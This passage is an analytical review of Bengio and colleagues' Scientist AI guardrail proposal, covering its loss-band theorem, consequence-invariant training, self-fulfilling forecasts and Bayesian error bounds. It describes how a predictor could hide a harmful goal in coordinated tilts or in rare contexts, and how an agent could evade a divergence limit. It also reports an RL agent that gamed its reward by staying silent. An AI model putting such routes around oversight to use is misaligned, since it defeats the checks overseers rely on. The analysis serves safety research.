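The paper says that the 1% is only illustrative and that its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the extremely small number comes almost entirely from assuming independence. A neural network uses the same parameters for all 10,000 judgments, so a general tendency to underestimate harm could affect every one of them. If one predictor in a million has a strong enough tendency, the dangerous share is at least one in a million, whether the plan requires 100 errors or 10,000.

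The errors don't have to add much loss either. As in the earlier threshold example, 10,000 false approvals add almost no loss if the honest risks are just above the threshold, and a great deal if they are far above it. Bengio and colleagues describe a sustained pattern of such errors as high-loss, which fits only the second case. The first case is less dangerous, though, because an honest guardrail would let through messages just below the threshold anyway. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable releases could add up to serious harm, and they separately assume that an honest guardrail keeps the total within limits.

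### Training that ignores consequences

The paper's case requires only that training doesn't select for harmful tilts, even if some tilts add little loss. When the correct odds are 50/50, log loss pushes reports of 51/49 and 49/51 equally weakly back toward the middle, regardless of what buyers do afterwards.

Developers could introduce such a preference by rewarding the predictor for the results of its deployed answers, or by choosing among saved versions based on their performance after release. Bengio and colleagues rule out both. Later observations can enter the dataset for a future training run, but only as ordinary records.

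The formal definition of consequence-invariant training uses relabellings of the future that leave the past unchanged and preserve all prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for a future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled counterpart alike. An objective that rewards a predictor for bringing about heads fails this test, because relabelling would change the reward. These relabellings leave the Bayesian posterior unchanged.

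The invariance requirement applies to the training process, and a trained predictor can still make lopsided errors. If suppliers A and B are interchangeable and the starting distribution treats them alike, training runs are equally likely to tilt toward A or B, but any single run may favour A. Invariance removes one reason for many separate tilts to serve the same end. The paper describes it as a strong requirement that is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour.

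### Forecasts that make themselves true

When a forecast influences what it predicts, several answers can be correct. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. Before each step, the system publishes its probability of an upward move. If the published figure is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. Outside that range, the true probability is the nearer endpoint.

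Every forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is therefore exactly right once published, so excess log loss doesn't distinguish between them, even though they lead to very different outcomes. A predictor that always publishes 3/4 raises the number by half a unit per step on average, to about 100 after 200 steps. If it always publishes 1/2, the number will be between −28 and 28 about 95% of the time after the same 200 steps.

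Scoring the predictor on what happens after publication would make the problem worse by rewarding forecasts that make the next move easier to predict. The expected log loss is 0.693 nats per step if it publishes 1/2 but only 0.562 if it publishes 1/4 or 3/4. Bengio warns against training a predictor to reduce its future errors because this would reward it for influencing the world.

In the Scientist AI design, the predictor answers questions such as "How likely is an upward move if we publish 60%?" That question has one correct answer, 60%. The surrounding software then selects the forecast to publish using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm.

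Consequence-invariance also limits the predictor itself. Reversing every random bit and every published forecast turns each possible history into an equally likely mirror image. Let b(z) be the forecast probability of an upward move from position z, minus 1/2. An invariant predictor must satisfy

b(−z) = −b(z)

The predictor can't always publish 3/4, and it can't steer the number toward 10 from every starting point, because any pull toward 10 requires an equal pull toward −10.

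The paper states two limits to this protection. First, it doesn't cover a target that is its own mirror image, so an invariant predictor may pull the number toward zero from both sides. It may also push the number away from zero by publishing 3/4 when the number is positive and 1/4 when it is negative. If the harmful event is reaching either 50 or −50, this rule makes it almost certain within 200 steps, whereas forecasts of 1/2 would keep its probability below one in a thousand.

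The second limit is that the protection depends on how many relabellings turn the harmful event into separate, equally likely events that the system can describe. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyse it. It may be serious, because it is hard to think of an equally likely counterpart to people losing the ability to shut an AI down.

### Are near-equal choices flat directions?

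A more detailed version of the theorem bounds the dangerous share within each band. The bound shrinks exponentially as the band's dimension grows, where dimension is roughly the number of separate questions on which predictors can differ. According to Remark B.4, the bound can break down if the harmful deviations lie along flat directions of the loss, where a predictor can change a lot with little increase in loss.

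Small tilts at near-equal choices add very little loss, so these choices are obvious candidates for carrying a hidden goal. But low loss at each choice isn't enough to coordinate the tilts. In the earlier example, one nat of excess loss is spread over 10,000 even choices. If every tilt favours the same supplier, the predictor moves about 71 choices to that supplier. If the directions are random, the tilts largely cancel, and the net effect is typically less than one choice. Fewer than one in 10^500 random combinations would move even half the maximum.

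Bengio and colleagues include a formula for this evenly shaped case, but it swaps the arguments of a KL divergence. For this example, their formula gives an upper limit on the share of about 10^−3,779, while the correct one gives about 10^−623. Both limits are negligible, and the main theorem doesn't depend on the formula.

A shared source of error changes the result far more. Suppose 1% of the variance in the tilts comes from a single influence on all 10,000 choices, and the rest is independent. At the same total loss, about one predictor in 100 million would then move at least half the maximum. If the shared part is 10%, about one in twelve would. So the geometry argument depends mainly on how flat the loss is along directions that shift many answers together.

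The subliminal learning experiments are some evidence that such directions exist in real networks, but they don't show how often ordinary training would produce a harmful shift along one.

Whether near-equal choices are the flattest also depends on how we measure a change. In percentage points they are, as Pinsker's inequality implies. The guardrail, however, compares log-odds. A small shift of s in the log-odds of an event with probability p adds about

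½ p(1 − p)s²

This is largest at a risk of 50%, 25 times smaller at 1%, and 250 times smaller at 0.1%. For a guardrail, the flattest directions are therefore those that change its estimates of rare harms.

The paper points out that networks usually start with log-odds near zero (probabilities near 50%), so dangerously low estimates of harm are rare at first. But most actions are harmless, so training has to lower most of those estimates. If it does this through shared parameters and goes slightly too far, it could create the kind of shared error that the independence calculation leaves out.

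### How wrong can an exact posterior be?

Even a predictor that reports the exact posterior gives some weight to false hypotheses, and some of those could describe a hidden actor with its own goals. A result by Ray Solomonoff limits how much they can distort its forecasts in total. Write μ for the true hypothesis, w for its prior weight, and ξ for the Bayesian mixture of all the hypotheses. The mixture contains μ with weight w, so for any text x,

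ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

Taking logarithms and averaging over texts drawn from μ gives

D(μ||ξ) ≤ ln(1/w)

*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* states this bound for sequences of unlimited length. The excess loss here is relative to the truth rather than to what the evidence supports.

If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is 69.3 nats. With a million choices that are truly even, the false hypotheses can move at most

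√(1,000,000 × 69.3/2) ≈ 5,900

of them, or 0.6%. With a billion, they can move at most about 186,000, or 0.02%. The influence of false hypotheses on each choice must eventually fade.

However, the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. The predictor could give a probability of 1% to each of 15 disasters that were certain to happen and still stay within the same 69.3 nats. The bound also holds only on average, though *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) derives versions that hold with high probability. And it assumes that the true hypothesis is in the mixture.

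### Rare contexts and diluted loss

The guarantee is much weaker for a predictor that only approximates the posterior. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits over a whole text. Under a hypothesis with prior weight w, the approximation can add a total squared error of order η/w, and they prove that no better general bound exists. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and η is a millionth of a bit, η/w is about 10²⁴, which is too large to be a useful bound. The added error is only of order η when averaged over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors.

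The proof uses a series of yes-or-no predictions and an opening passage that is rare under the mixture but certain under one hypothesis. It replaces the predictor's next N forecasts after that passage with 50/50 and leaves all the others unchanged. If the passage has probability r, this adds at most rN bits to the expected loss. When r is one in a million, replacing 10,000 forecasts in a row adds at most 0.01 bits.

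Those forecasts are useless but not misleading. A falsely reassuring forecast that gave a probability of 0.1% to a certain event would add about ten bits, so the same 0.01 bits would allow 1,000 of them. In either case, the average loss can stay very low despite a long run of related errors if they all occur in the same rare context.

Averaging the loss over many kinds of question dilutes it in the same way. To address this, Bengio and colleagues require safety-query coverage, which means that questions about the specified harm must have at least a minimum share of the weight in the training objective. If the objective uses log loss, the average excess is 0.0001 nats, and safety questions have 1% of the weight, then the average excess on safety questions can be at most 0.01 nats. That still allows a 50% probability to shift by seven percentage points. If safety questions had only a millionth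 of the weight, the limit would be 100 nats.

The requirement sets a minimum for safety questions as a group, but not for each question. If the questions are weighted equally and a harmful plan needs errors on only one in a thousand, the predictor can have an excess of 10 nats on each of those, enough to report a 50% risk as less than one in a billion.

Li and Teng also prove an intermediate result that supports targeted training. If no type of task is more than C times as common in use as in training, the bound on the error grows with log C + Cη. Developers can reduce C by adding real or synthetic examples of rare but important situations, but this helps only with situations they know to include.

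### Why a small divergence may not constrain an agent

The inequality that keeps a Bayesian mixture close to the truth also keeps it close to every other hypothesis it contains, including descriptions of harmful behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters when developers train an agent with rewards and limit how far it diverges from a predictor that imitates trusted people.

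Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1% because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator's excess loss is only about 0.01 nats. An agent that takes the action 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the trusted people. So the agent can diverge greatly from the trusted people even when both have small divergences from the imitator.

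Their main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For every hypothesis about how people behave, the mixture contains another that makes the same predictions until some new event, then predicts actions that pursue the agent's reward. Past data can't separate the two, because their predictions have been identical so far. If describing the switch takes 100 extra bits, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first one's weight. An agent can then follow the second hypothesis after the event with a total divergence of about 69 nats, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before run out extremely slowly.

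Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and was rewarded for positive sentiment in a simulated student's replies. They limited the agent's divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a whole 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring model rated as neutral, and that was enough reward for the agent to settle on silence.

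Most of the divergence came at the start, when the agent switched to silence. Staying silent added little, because the original model also expected silence to continue. In longer conversations with the same total limit, silence was at least as frequent, even though the average divergence per token was lower. The paper concludes that developers should monitor the total divergence. A separate language model preferred the original teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent in 85%.

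The experiment shows that a small divergence can switch a model to simple, unwanted behaviour. It doesn't confirm the whole theorem, which concerns ideal Bayesian predictors and much more capable agents.

As a remedy, the paper recommends the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses assigns, and the remaining probability is the chance that it requests help from a person. If those hypotheses include the true description of the trusted people, the imitator never overestimates how likely they are to take an action. A limit on divergence from the imitator then guarantees the same limit on divergence from the people. The requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody has found a practical way to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

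This result applies to an agent that developers tune with rewards while using a predictor like Scientist AI's as the reference. It doesn't apply directly to the predictor itself, which isn't trained with rewards. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of agents built on their predictor to future work.

### Published objections

One objection is that the best predictor might be a consequentialist, meaning a system that chooses its outputs for their effects. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a commenter replies that developers normally fit predictors to past observations, without an agent inside trying to make its forecasts come true. The counterargument is that the model with the best fit to the past may still be a consequentialist, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics.

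Bengio and colleagues argue that an internal optimiser would either show up in the explanations the system has to give for its answers or have to maintain a rare pattern of errors on safety questions. They don't claim that one is impossible. The first part of their argument is incomplete, because they accept that a network may encode knowledge it can't put into words. The second part is weaker against an optimiser that predicts honestly almost everywhere and deviates only in a rare context, because those deviations would hardly affect the average loss.

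*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that honest answers can be dangerous too. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent. Such an answer doesn't require a hidden goal, so the loss-band theorem doesn't address it. Preventing harm would then depend on the guardrail and the people using the answer.

The post also argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting in the world. A commenter responds that the order of events and the causal language in human writing already provide a lot of information. The post's other concern is that training on human text could bring back the malicious characters in that text. The Scientist AI design is meant to prevent this by recording most text as "this person wrote X" and treating the truth of X as a separate question. In his talk, Bengio says he can't completely rule out that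 the meanings of those separate statements will drift during training, and he suggests testing for it.

*AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system. That system would use the predictor to anticipate risks, alongside independent verification and operational controls, so that safety doesn't depend on the predictor alone.
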